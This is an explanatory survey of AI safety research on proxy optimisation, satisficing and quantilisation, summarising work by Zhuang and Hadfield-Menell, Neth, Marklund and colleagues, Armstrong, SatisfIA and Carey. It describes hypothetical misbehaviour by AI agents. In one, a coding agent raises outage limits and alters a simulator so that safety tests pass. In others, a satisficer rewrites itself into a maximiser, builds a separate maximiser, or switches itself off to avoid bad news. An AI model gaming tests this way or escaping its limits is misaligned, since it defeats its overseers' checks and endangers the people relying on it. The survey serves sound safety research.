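Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. If none can fall below 0, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and 0 of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, which starts with high diversity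 and well-being, the true value rises at first, then levels off and falls. Whichever two features the system maximises, people eventually end up worse off than at the start.

Running the uncounted features down to their minimum isn't always harmful, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for a condition that guarantees harm. They choose a level of true value and consider every state within the available resources that is worth at least that much, ignoring the lower limits on features. They require this set to be compact, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the resources or brings true value below the chosen level. This tends to hold when each feature has diminishing returns.

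If the set of states whose true value is at least a given level is compact for every level, then maximising any incomplete proxy eventually takes the true value below any given level, provided that an uncounted feature can fall far enough. Among the states at or above a given level, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can still raise the proxy by taking a little more from an uncounted feature, so the state that maximises the proxy must have a true value below the level.

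### Two conditions in place of one

Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. In his example, the true value is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the agent maximises x alone.

| State | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fairly good start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
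| A poorer start | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The best possible state | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| After maximising x | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The true value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the agent starts from (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts from (2, 2). Neth calls the compactness condition too weak because it holds whether the agent does harm or good. The theorem guarantees harm only if y can fall far enough. For instance, if y could fall to −10, the agent would lower it that far to raise x only from 4.25 to 4.32, and the true value would be about −5.7.

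Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because no utility function with a lower limit can satisfy it. Suppose we replace x + y with 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y)), which ranks every state in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The condition no longer holds, but the agent still moves from (3, 3) to a worse state, so a lower limit on utility doesn't make the proxy safe.

He proposes two other conditions:

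- Minimal Balance: in every state with the highest possible true value, at least one uncounted feature is above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some uncounted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Maximising the proxy never leads to the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and it eventually leaves people worse off than they are now if Actual Balance holds. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3). One of Neth's own cases is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department may gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but publishing a flood of papers with no significance would leave it worse off than it is now.

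These conditions also require much less of the true value. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, while Actual Balance depends on a ranking of states from better to worse, which may have gaps. A town may not know how much children's reading its archive is worth, but still be sure that losing the whole archive would leave the town worse off.

Assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. Under this condition, losing a certain feature would be worse than the present, and we already know that the agent will eliminate every feature the proxy leaves out. But the condition is still useful to designers, because they can judge without a formula whether the proxy leaves out anything that would be this bad to lose. Neth acknowledges that his results concern only the long run, and that an agent with too little control over the world might never push the omitted features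 to their minimum.

He also calculates that, in the example, the best possible state is worth about 2.4 more than the state the agent reaches by maximising the proxy. It would therefore be worth giving up as much as 2.4 in value to find the true utility function and maximise that instead. Maximising the proxy is 1.75 worse than staying at (3, 3) and 0.25 better than staying at (2, 2).

### Changing the proxy or stopping in time

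According to Neth, a utility function that includes everything people care about is too complicated to write down, and one that is simple enough to write down will eventually fail as a proxy for what they care about. Obeying the axioms of expected utility theory does not help, since the axioms allow bad utility functions as well as good ones.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In the first, the agent keeps every uncounted feature at its present level. If it started from (3, 3) and held y at 3, it could raise x only to 3.58, and the true value would be 6.58, close to the best possible. But it is hard to design an agent that leaves a long and unknown list of features unchanged.

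Their other remedy is for people to replace the proxy as conditions change. They define a feature's sensitivity as the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. At (4, 1), for example, a unit of resources adds about 0.09 to the true value if spent on x and about 0.72 if spent on y, so people should switch the proxy to y. If the agent never wastes resources and people change the proxy often enough, each step is an improvement until the most important features are about equally sensitive. If the agent could waste resources, it might destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies eventually leads to the best possible state.

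Neth objects that to do this, people would need to measure every feature and its effect on the true value. If they could, they would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies is safer than using one, but they can still all leave out something that nobody knows how to measure.

His advice, which he calls "chill optimization", is to use the best proxy available, stop when things start to get worse, and look for a better proxy. Suppose the agent in the example uses up the spare resources first. The true value rises from 6 to 6.58 and starts to fall only when the agent takes resources from y. An observer who could tell that life was getting worse, but not by how much, would know to stop there.

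This advice doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the true value may fall from the start. It also depends on people noticing the change in time, but the harm may appear only after a delay or have another cause, such as a natural disaster. Finally, the advice only works if a capable AI system lets people switch it off. Neth considers ensuring this difficult, but probably easier than finding an ideal proxy for every situation.

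### How much information a safe proxy needs

If proxies fail because they leave things out, designers might try to add more. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information about people's values a proxy would need before a highly capable agent could safely maximise it. The paper considers only "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

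Marklund and colleagues begin by comparing two kinds of ignorance. A robot that moves at random will probably fall over and lie there, doing little good or harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen objective may rearrange the whole world to get a high score, and the result will probably be terrible for people. In their model, the second robot is dangerous because it is competent. They call a system's performance catastrophic if its average true reward is below a threshold, V, set between these two results.

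Their theorem gives a lower limit on the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / p) × D(V, b)

Here b is the average true reward from maximising the best objective someone could choose without knowing anything about people's values or the environment, plus half the standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability b. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The other factor depends on p. For each outcome, a capable agent has some chance of bringing it about if it tries, and p is the highest of these chances.

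The factor 1 / p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If the agent can reach any particular outcome with probability 1/100, a designer who lists safe outcomes in order of preference, with each later one as a fallback, will need to list about 100 on average to include one the agent can reach.

Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent raises the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The agent's score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. Designers could forbid this once they had thought of it, but there are too many other possible failures to list.

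In this example, an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe. Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one record might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of records. No designer could supply that much information.

The estimate depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If V is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits, however long each record is. With p at one in a billion, the proxy would need 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is easy to supply. It would need terabytes for each outcome only if safe records were an extremely small share of all possible records. They may be, since nearly all possible records are noise. But designers could rule out noise with a short rule. The theorem doesn't account for this because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned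 one blackout is bad would learn nothing about any other blackout.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, which sorts outcomes into groups and assumes the agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. They argue that the information needed could still be enormous, because a group may be no easier to reach than any single outcome in it. This is true if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. That condition seems wrong for a broad group such as "the lights stay on all year", because a competent agent could almost always reach some outcome in the group, even though it could hardly ever produce a specific one. For groups like this, p is close to 1 and the theorem implies that very little information is needed.

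The theorem also assumes that what people value is unrelated to what is attainable, and that designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing the second assumption by letting the agent keep asking people questions and updating the proxy.

They also prove a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However strictly the information in the proxy is limited, some proxy and some amount of optimisation pressure let the agent do better than the best uninformed behaviour. They limit the pressure with a penalty on KL divergence from that behaviour. The result requires only that some policies that look equally good to an uninformed agent sometimes differ in their actual results. Too much pressure still leads to catastrophe, and the proof doesn't give designers a way to find a suitable proxy or the right amount of pressure.

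### Proxies that are almost right

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) take another approach to how accurate a proxy must be. They assume that training guarantees a certain accuracy and examine what can still go wrong in three kinds of world. They call a proxy catastrophic if the true value always approaches its lowest possible level as the agent's optimisation pressure increases without limit.

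The first kind of world has a finite number of states, and training limits the share of states on which the agent and humans disagree. If people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass training unless it requires them to agree on every state. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
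| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four settings, but it values the crash most. Suppose it starts with all four equally likely, multiplies the probability of each by e^(k × its value), where k is the optimisation pressure, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The chance of a crash is about 31% when k is 1 and about 70% when k is 10, and it approaches 100% as k increases. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, and a mistake about one of them could be enough to cause the same problem.

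If people do rate some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about all of those as well as the worst state, because otherwise the agent might choose a perfect one. If nine of 100 states are perfect, the proxy must be wrong about at least 10% of the states.

In the second kind of world, states vary continuously and so do the value functions. Training ensures that the agent and humans rarely disagree by more than a small amount. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy always exists, however small this amount is and however rare the larger disagreements are. They build one by adding a very thin spike to the human value function at the worst state, so that the agent values this state most. If the spike covers a millionth of the possible states, a thousand random tests would miss it 99.9% of the time.

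The third kind of world is also described by a list of features, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, but here the proxy counts all of them. It may still give them the wrong relative weights. Cross and colleagues show that for every state in which no feature can be improved without reducing another, some proxy leads the agent there. The result can therefore be as bad as the worst of these states, but no worse. For example, a restaurant agent whose proxy counts both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

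These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the proxy with the spike is not a natural one. Estimating how likely training is to produce a catastrophic proxy would require knowing how probable each proxy is. They suggest assuming that training favours simple functions, but the estimate would then depend on which programming language is used to measure simplicity, a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann also encountered.

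Moderate errors can be fairly harmless. In Neth's example, if the proxy gives y half the correct weight, the agent reaches a true value of 6.47, compared with the best possible 6.64. With a tenth of the correct weight, it reaches 5.05. It eliminates y completely only if the weight is a nineteenth of the correct one or less. This supports Grace's suspicion that small, diffuse errors are less dangerous than leaving something out, though the result depends on the shape of the trade-off.

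Designers could improve on random testing by searching for the states that the proxy scores highest and examining those. In the railway example, this would immediately reveal the crash. But a more capable agent may later find high-scoring states that the designers' search missed, or the designers may not recognise what is wrong with the ones they find.

Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a proxy with too little information leads to catastrophe on average, not just in the worst case. The objection about likelihood therefore does not work against them. The better reply is that people's values have patterns, which a system can learn from much less information than a list of independent outcomes would require.

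### Whether anyone can find the breaking point in advance

Maier and colleagues argue that if a proxy is useful up to some point and harmful beyond it, designers can't know where that point is before they reach it. They distinguish three regimes, based on how often very large errors occur compared with very large true values. More optimisation keeps helping in the benign regime, becomes useless in the weak regime and makes things worse in the strong regime. To know which regime applies, designers would have to know how the proxy's errors are distributed. They can't work this out, because the error is the difference between the proxy and the true value, and nobody can write the true value down.

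Training adds further errors. Even if designers could state their objective perfectly, the trained system would not quite maximise it, because the model can represent only some behaviours, learns from limited data, and is found by an imperfect search. Maier and colleagues conclude that the strong regime is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers need to limit optimisation.

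Their argument assumes too quickly that people can't measure what they can't write down. A librarian with no formula can still judge a sample of plans, and the library can compare her judgements with the proxy scores. If the two start to diverge among the highest-scoring plans in the sample, the library has found a breaking point without defining the true value. But an ordinary sample contains few extreme plans, and those are the ones that a stronger search will find. Judging 1,000 plans gives the library little evidence about a kind of error that affects one plan in a million. Measurement can therefore locate a breaking point within the tested range, but it can't rule out another one beyond it.

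The same uncertainty makes it hard to set a limit. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or using a model that is too small to optimise any further. But nobody can measure a margin from an unknown point, so developers have to base the limit on something they do know, such as behaviour they have already observed to be safe.

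## Satisficing: stopping at good enough

The simplest way to limit optimisation is to set a threshold. A satisficer accepts any option whose score reaches the threshold and does not look for a better one.

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, argued that the standard model of rational choice demands too much of people. It requires them to have a value for every outcome, a complete ranking of outcomes and a probability for each one, and he saw no evidence that anyone manages this in a complicated choice. He suggested that people often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead. For example, someone selling a house might regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. The $15,000 is the seller's aspiration level.

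The seller takes the first offer that reaches the level. The level tends to rise when satisfactory offers are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, though a persistent searcher may keep it fixed and look for more options. Simon later called this way of choosing "satisficing".

Satisficing can save a lot of work. In the middle of a chess game, the next eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ variations. Simon looked for clearly winning positions and for a move that would lead to one whatever the opponent did. In each of two positions he tried, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play.

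### Reasons to stop early

A threshold may simply be a tool for maximising. Suppose the seller has three days, and each day's best offer is equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000. On the last day she must take whatever comes, which averages $15,000, so on the second day she should refuse anything below $15,000. This makes the last two days worth 0.5 × $17,500 + 0.5 × $15,000 = $16,250, so on the first day she should refuse anything below $16,250. To calculate these thresholds, she needs to know how likely each offer is. Simon expects a real seller to start with a high price and adjust it as offers arrive.

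Some philosophers have defended satisficing as a view about what people ought to do. Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends on its results, and its usual form requires the act with the best results. In the 1980s Michael Slote defended a less demanding version that permits any act with good enough results, and Ben Bradley later argued against it. One difficulty is that this version may permit someone to prevent a better result. Suppose 60 is good enough for the town library, and volunteers are about to start reading clubs worth 70. A librarian could block the clubs for no reason and leave the town with school sessions worth 66, which is still good enough. Chappell (2017) calls this kind of implication absurd and contrary to the theory's motivation, and argues that the theory's defenders must be more careful about where "good enough" enters it.

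Distrust of the score gives AI designers a different reason to stop early. A threshold can limit the optimiser's curse. In the earlier example of equally good plans, an agent that takes the first plan whose estimate is at least 1 above the true value overestimates it by about 1.53 on average, however long the list is. Taking the plan with the highest estimate gives about the same average overestimate with ten plans, and more than twice as much with a thousand.

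A developer could apply satisficing to a language model's answers without retraining the model. The model would write drafts one at a time, one reward model would score each draft for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and the system would send the first draft that met a set threshold on both. If the system instead wrote twenty drafts, discarded the harmful ones and sent whichever remaining draft scored highest for helpfulness, it would still be maximising that score, so it would tend to pick drafts that the helpfulness model overrates.

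### Thresholds on several scores

Simon also applied his rule to values that have no common unit. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and prestige without knowing how much one is worth in terms of another. They can set a minimum for each and accept any job that meets all three.

The library could choose a use for its spare room in this way. If it requires a score of at least 5 for children's reading and 3 for the archive, then X (8, 3), Y (5, 6) and W (6, 4) all pass, and Z (4, 2) fails. The library doesn't have to decide how much children's reading is worth relative to the archive. If the required scores were 4 and 2, Z would pass too, although X and Y both beat it on both scores. A satisficer can therefore accept a plan that an agent choosing among maximal options would rule out.

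### Which acceptable plan

Suppose the library agent accepts any plan with at least 70 recorded visits. School sessions (C), reading clubs (D) and paying people to walk in and out (E) all pass, but their true values are 66, 70 and −100. The agent's choice among them depends on how it searches.

| How the agent searches | Plan it accepts | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Most common plan first | C | 66 |
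| Equal chance of each acceptable plan | C, D or E | 12 on average |
| Quickest plan to set up first | E, if paying people is quickest | −100 |
| Highest score first | E | −100 |

The third row is the most worrying because it looks like a sensible way to save effort. The agent could start paying people tomorrow, whereas school sessions require agreements with teachers. Satisficing lacks a rule for choosing among good-enough options, and quantilisers supply one by sampling from ordinary behaviour.

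Moving the threshold does not exclude E, because E has the highest score and so passes any minimum that another plan passes. Above 80, it is the only plan left. Simon's rule for adjusting the threshold makes this worse for a capable agent. If the agent easily finds plans that score 70, the rule raises its threshold to 80 and then towards 100. Simon pointed out that these adjustments tend to leave only about one satisfactory option, which helped his theory predict what people would choose. For an agent that works from a proxy, the threshold gradually stops limiting optimisation.

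### When the level is out of reach

A threshold can also be too high. If the library requires 110 visits, none of the five plans passes, so a persistent agent will look for stranger plans, whose scores are less trustworthy.

Researchers study how to set the aspiration level using bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, or arms, without knowing how much each pays on average. They usually measure performance by regret, the total amount by which the chosen arms' average payouts fall short of the best arm's. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) describes an earlier measure, by Michel and Ortner, that counts only shortfalls below the aspiration level. Suppose three arms pay 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on average, and the aspiration level is 0.6. Each choice of the middle arm adds 0.2 to ordinary regret but nothing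 to Michel and Ortner's measure.

The agent that Shinriki and colleagues study gives each arm a value of

share of past trials × (average payout so far − aspiration level)

and picks the arm with the highest value. Suppose it has spent 80% of its trials on an arm that has paid 0.7 on average and 20% on one that has paid 0.5. If its level is 0.6, the values are 0.08 and −0.02, so it stays with the better arm. If its level is 0.9, the values are −0.16 and −0.08, so it switches to the arm it has tried less. The agent explores while it is short of its target and settles down once it has reached it. Animals may change their behaviour in a similar way, since those that expect too little food tend to prefer variable sources, while those that expect enough tend to prefer reliable ones.

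Earlier work proved that this agent's total regret stays below a fixed limit if its level lies between the average payouts of the two best arms. But then only the best arm meets the level, so satisficing requires finding the best arm, just as maximising does, and whoever sets the level has to know roughly what that arm pays.

Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight arms, each with a randomly drawn chance of paying out. With the level set at 1.0, the highest possible payout, the agent never settled on an arm and its regret kept growing at a steady rate. A version that lowered its level in response to evidence had less regret and also beat SAT-UCB+, an earlier satisficing method. This supports Simon's view that the level should fall when search fails. However, the agents observed the payouts that mattered, so the results do not show how satisficing performs with a misleading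 proxy.

### Building a maximiser as an acceptable plan

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. Suppose a satisficer's target is an expected total of at least 9 paper clips. A maximiser in the same position would expect at least as many as the satisficer, because it always takes the best option. The satisficer can therefore pursue its target by becoming a maximiser. This may be the easiest route if the agent can easily rewrite its own code and every other route needs a complicated plan. Armstrong allows one exception, where other agents penalise maximisers.

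"Want" is often too strong a word, because a satisficer whose present plan already reaches 9 has no reason to rewrite itself. Armstrong replies to a commenter that options that both reach the target are equally satisfactory, so the agent has no reason to avoid the dangerous one either.

Another commenter describes a case in which a satisficer does need to become a maximiser. Sally, whose target is an expected 9 paper clips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paper clips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she can take 10 instead. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. If she were a maximiser, she would take the 10, which raises her expected total to 9 and meets the target.

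Sally could avoid rewriting herself by deciding in advance to refuse the first prize. An agent that chooses whole strategies rather than single moves would do this anyway. It would act like a maximiser in this game, but in games where several strategies reach the target, it could choose among them on other grounds.

The argument also depends on what the threshold applies to. An agent that needs an expected score of 9 would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paper clips, because the expected number is 10. A designer can prevent this by capping the score at 9, which makes the gamble almost worthless. But an agent with a capped score is a maximiser, and it will go to great lengths to be sure of reaching the cap, for instance by counting its paper clips over and over.

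A cap does not protect the library either. Suppose the library caps the score at 70 visits, and the actual number is equally likely to be 20 above or 20 below the forecast. C gets 90 or 50 visits, so its capped score averages 60. D averages 65. E gets at least 80 visits either way, so it averages 70. The agent still chooses E, because E's forecast is furthest above the cap.

A satisficer forbidden to change its own code could still build a separate maximiser, which might keep working after the satisficer had stopped. Armstrong thinks it would be very tricky to write a rule against creating a maximiser "or something similar". He also considers requiring the satisficer to keep its expected score above the threshold in future, but it could meet that requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the target, so that no bad news could lower its expectations.

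Whether a satisficer builds a maximiser depends on how it searches, as does the choice of E. The threshold permits both running the school sessions and building a maximiser. A library agent that considers ordinary plans first will accept the school sessions and stop. An agent that looks for the plan requiring the least work may find it easier to write a maximiser than to negotiate with a dozen schools.

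### Targets with an upper limit

The simplest form of Armstrong's argument fails if the target also has an upper limit. If the library wants between 70 and 90 visits, C and D pass but E does not. Building a machine that maximised visits would not meet this target, because the machine would overshoot it. Armstrong's *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) describes a satisficer with a lower and an upper bound, but claims only that this satisficer does not turn into a maximiser directly. The satisficer could still build a machine that maximises the chance of staying within the bounds.

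A range does not make the proxy more accurate either. The agent could record 80 visits by paying fewer people to walk in and out. If the range applies to the expected score, the agent could also toss a coin to choose between E and the usual hours. The expected number of visits would be 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75, which is within the range, but the expected true value would be −25.

SatisfIA is a research project on agents with targets of this kind. Its simplest agent has to make the expected total of one measure equal a given number. The agent can do this whenever the number lies between the lowest and highest expected totals it can achieve, because it can randomise between the two extremes. But an agent told to restore the global temperature to its pre-industrial level might then randomise between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect. To avoid such extreme mixtures,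 the project's algorithm looks for intermediate actions and passes the target on from one step to the next.

In one of its examples, an agent goes shopping for apples. It always reaches the market if it walks, but the bus arrives before closing time only two times in three. At the market it can buy 3 apples or 6. Suppose the target is an average of 3 apples.

- If the agent walks, it can average anything from 3 to 6 apples. The target is at the bottom of this range, so it buys 3.
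- If it takes the bus, it can average anything from 2 to 4. The target is halfway along this range, so on reaching the market it aims for the halfway point between 3 and 6, which is 4.5. It tosses a coin to decide between 3 apples and 6.

Taking the bus yields an average of 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 apples, but the agent is equally likely to bring home 0, 3 or 6. Walking always yields 3. Both options meet the required average, so the designer needs a further criterion, such as low variance, if the agent is to prefer walking.

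### Aspirations for several measures

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this design to several measures. The user specifies an aspiration set of acceptable combinations of expected totals. For example, someone who wants ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each would accept any combination in which the oranges and apples add up to 10 and the cost is at most €10. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. The agent never adds the measures into a single score, and a higher total need not be better.

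Before it acts, the agent works out the expected totals for a few reference policies. With two measures it uses three policies, whose totals form the corners of a triangle. It can reach any point inside the triangle by mixing the policies, so the triangle has to overlap the aspiration set. At each step the agent then does the following:

1. It picks one candidate action freely from all those available. It also picks one balancing action for each corner of the triangle, to pull the expected totals in that direction if necessary.
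2. For each candidate, it shifts the aspiration set until it fits within what that action can achieve, and shrinks the set if it is too large.
3. It chooses a candidate at random, using probabilities that keep the average of the shifted sets inside the original one. It makes the freely chosen action as likely as this allows.
4. It acts, observes the new situation, and again shifts and shrinks the set to fit what it can achieve from there.

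Shrinking the target gives the agent more freedom now but less later, as an example with one measure shows. Suppose the library wants an average of 4 to 6 school sessions a week. The freely chosen plan would lead to 6 to 8, depending on later choices, and a balancing plan would lead to 2 to 4. If the agent keeps the full width of its target, it has to choose each plan half the time. If it halves the width, it aims for 6 to 7 under the first plan and 3 to 4 under the second, and it can choose the first plan up to two times in three. If it aims for exactly 6, it can always choose the first plan.

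Dima and colleagues prove that the agent's expected totals will fall within the aspiration set if its model of the world is correct and the reference policies are suitable. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states in which the agent can never return to a state it has left. The amount of preparatory calculation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. They could not prove how long it takes to find the reference policies, but their simulations suggest that the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of measures.

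Safety criteria help select the candidate actions in the first step. The agent might prefer actions that produce little variance or that resemble a default policy learned from people. Another criterion, disordering potential, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried or malfunctioned. If each available action leads with certainty to a different final state, disordering potential is the natural logarithm of the number of actions, about 0.7 for two actions and 6.9 for a thousand. An agent that avoids high disordering potential stays out of positions from which it could cause much disorder.

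Dima and colleagues advise against minimising these criteria, because that would reintroduce the optimisation they want to avoid. They suggest that the agent choose at random but make riskier actions less likely. For instance, if the weighted risk scores of two actions differ by 2, the agent could be e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to choose the safer one. They also think randomness itself offers modest protection, since a randomly chosen action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

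### What the user still has to decide

The proof concerns averages, and a good average can include disasters. The user can also set limits on an event's probability by adding a measure that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, because the expected value of that measure is the event's probability. A library could require at least a 95% chance of staying open and at most a 1% chance of losing its archive. But the user has to think of these events in advance, which the owner of the Outcome Pump failed to do.

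The measures may also miss harm that occurs after the task ends. SatisfIA's agent then becomes inactive, and the totals exclude anything later, so a machine it had built could keep within the target during the task and cause damage afterwards. The project also assumes that engineers will write the decision algorithm by hand instead of letting it emerge from training. This rules out a single large neural network that chooses its own actions, so engineers cannot simply add the design to a language model through further training.

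The design also does not protect anything that the measures leave out. In Neth's example of happiness (x) and beauty (y), an agent that only has to bring x to 3.5 leaves enough resources for y to reach 3.12. The true value could then be 6.62, almost the best possible. But it could also be as low as 3.5, because the target does not include y and the agent may choose any action that brings x to 3.5.

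## Quantilising and penalties for leaving ordinary behaviour

A quantiliser picks at random among the best-scoring plans, weighting each plan by how common it is in ordinary practice. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement from her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests using as the base distribution a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The agent then does the following:

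1. It ranks the options by their proxy score.
2. It works down from the top until the base probabilities of the options it has passed add up to q. If the last option would take the total above q, it counts only the part it needs.
3. It draws one of these options at random, after dividing their probabilities by q so that they add up to 1.

If q is 1, the agent reproduces ordinary practice. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser, except that it never takes an option that has zero probability in ordinary practice. When there are too many options to list, the agent can draw a large sample from the base distribution and pick at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the sample.

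### The 1/q bound

A quantiliser can make an option more likely only by dividing its base probability by q. If D(a) is the base probability of option a and Q(a) is its new probability, then Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm that the proxy leaves out. The expected cost is

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

so it is at most 1/q times the expected cost of ordinary practice. With q = 0.1, the agent does at most ten times as much harm on average as people already do.

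The proof works for every non-negative cost, so designers don't have to define the harm they are worried about. They only need to be confident that ordinary practice causes very little of it.

Quantilising gets the highest average proxy score of any method guaranteed not to raise the expected harm of any kind more than 1/q-fold. Such a method can't make any option more than 1/q times likelier than under ordinary behaviour, because all the harm might come from that option. Within that limit, an agent gets the highest average proxy score by giving the best-scoring options as much probability as it can, which is what a quantiliser does. However, quantilising may not be the best way to raise the true value.

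The bound depends on the random draw. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) warns that an agent can do arbitrarily badly if it always takes the action with the highest weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to people's behaviour. Suppose the library agent adds 5 × ln D(a) to each plan's recorded visits. Plan E, paying people to walk in and out, still scores highest, with 77 against 68 for the reading clubs. The agent now always chooses E, so E is a hundred times as likely as in ordinary practice.

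### The library as a quantiliser

The last column of this table is for an agent with a KL penalty, a method explained below.

| Plan | Ordinary practice | q = 0.3 | q = 0.1 | KL penalty, temperature 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: usual hours | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| B: evening hours | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C: school sessions | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.28 |
| D: reading clubs | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
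| E: paying people | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Average proxy score | 60.2 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 67.3 |
| Average true value | 55.9 | 61.7 | 53.0 | 51.2 |

With q = 0.3, the agent does better than ordinary practice because it replaces the usual hours with school sessions and reading clubs and still rarely chooses E. With q = 0.1, the proxy score rises further but the true value falls to 53, because the agent chooses E one time in ten. Any q above about 0.13 improves on ordinary practice, and 0.3 happens to be the best setting.

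A satisficer can behave exactly like a quantiliser. Suppose its threshold is 70 visits, and it draws plans from ordinary practice until one passes. It accepts C, D or E in proportion to their base probabilities of 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, which makes it the q = 0.3 quantiliser. But a fixed threshold can be less safe than a fixed q. If the library raises its threshold to 90, only E passes and the cap rises from 3.3 to 100. An agent with a fixed q keeps the same cap however high the scores are.

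A satisficer might build a maximiser. The random draw also helps with this worry because, MIRI argues, maximising is not necessarily a good way to quantilise. If the library's staff would build a maximiser one time in a million, the agent with q = 0.3 does so at most 3.3 times in a million.

### When quantilising beats imitation

Carey analyses which method gives the best guarantee when designers know only roughly how the proxy can go wrong. He writes the true value as the proxy score plus a hidden part, which he assumes averages at least −k in ordinary practice. The reasoning is that a teacher may forget to mention a mistake that she rarely makes herself.

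If the hidden part is never positive, the proxy can overrate a plan but never underrate it. A quantiliser's true value is then at least its average proxy score minus k/q, and no other method gives a better guarantee. In the library, the proxy overrates plans by 4.3 on average (k = 4.3), so with q = 0.3 the guarantee is 74 − 4.3/0.3 ≈ 59.7. The best guarantee, 59.8, comes from q = 0.6. A designer could therefore choose q = 0.6 and be sure of improving on ordinary practice, even if she knew only the average error and not which plan was overrated.

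She would first have to estimate that average, which depends heavily on E, a plan that the library follows one time in a hundred. If she judged a sample of 100 plans, there would be a 37% chance that it did not include E. In that case she would put k at about 2.3 and choose q = 0.3, expecting at least 66.3 but getting 61.7.

A quantiliser can do worse than ordinary practice if the proxy underrates some plans. Suppose the usual hours give staff time to look after the archive, so that plan A is really worth 80 instead of 50. Ordinary practice is now worth 67.9, but the quantiliser still gets 61.7 because it has stopped choosing A. Carey shows that when the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee. When the hidden loss has a known limit but the hidden benefit does not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximising, depending on the numbers.

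This is a serious restriction for values that nobody can define, because people often do useful things without being able to say why, and a proxy is likely to miss those things. MIRI also acknowledges that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. The bound allows the harms of such actions to grow and does not require the agent to keep their benefits.

### Carey's three tests

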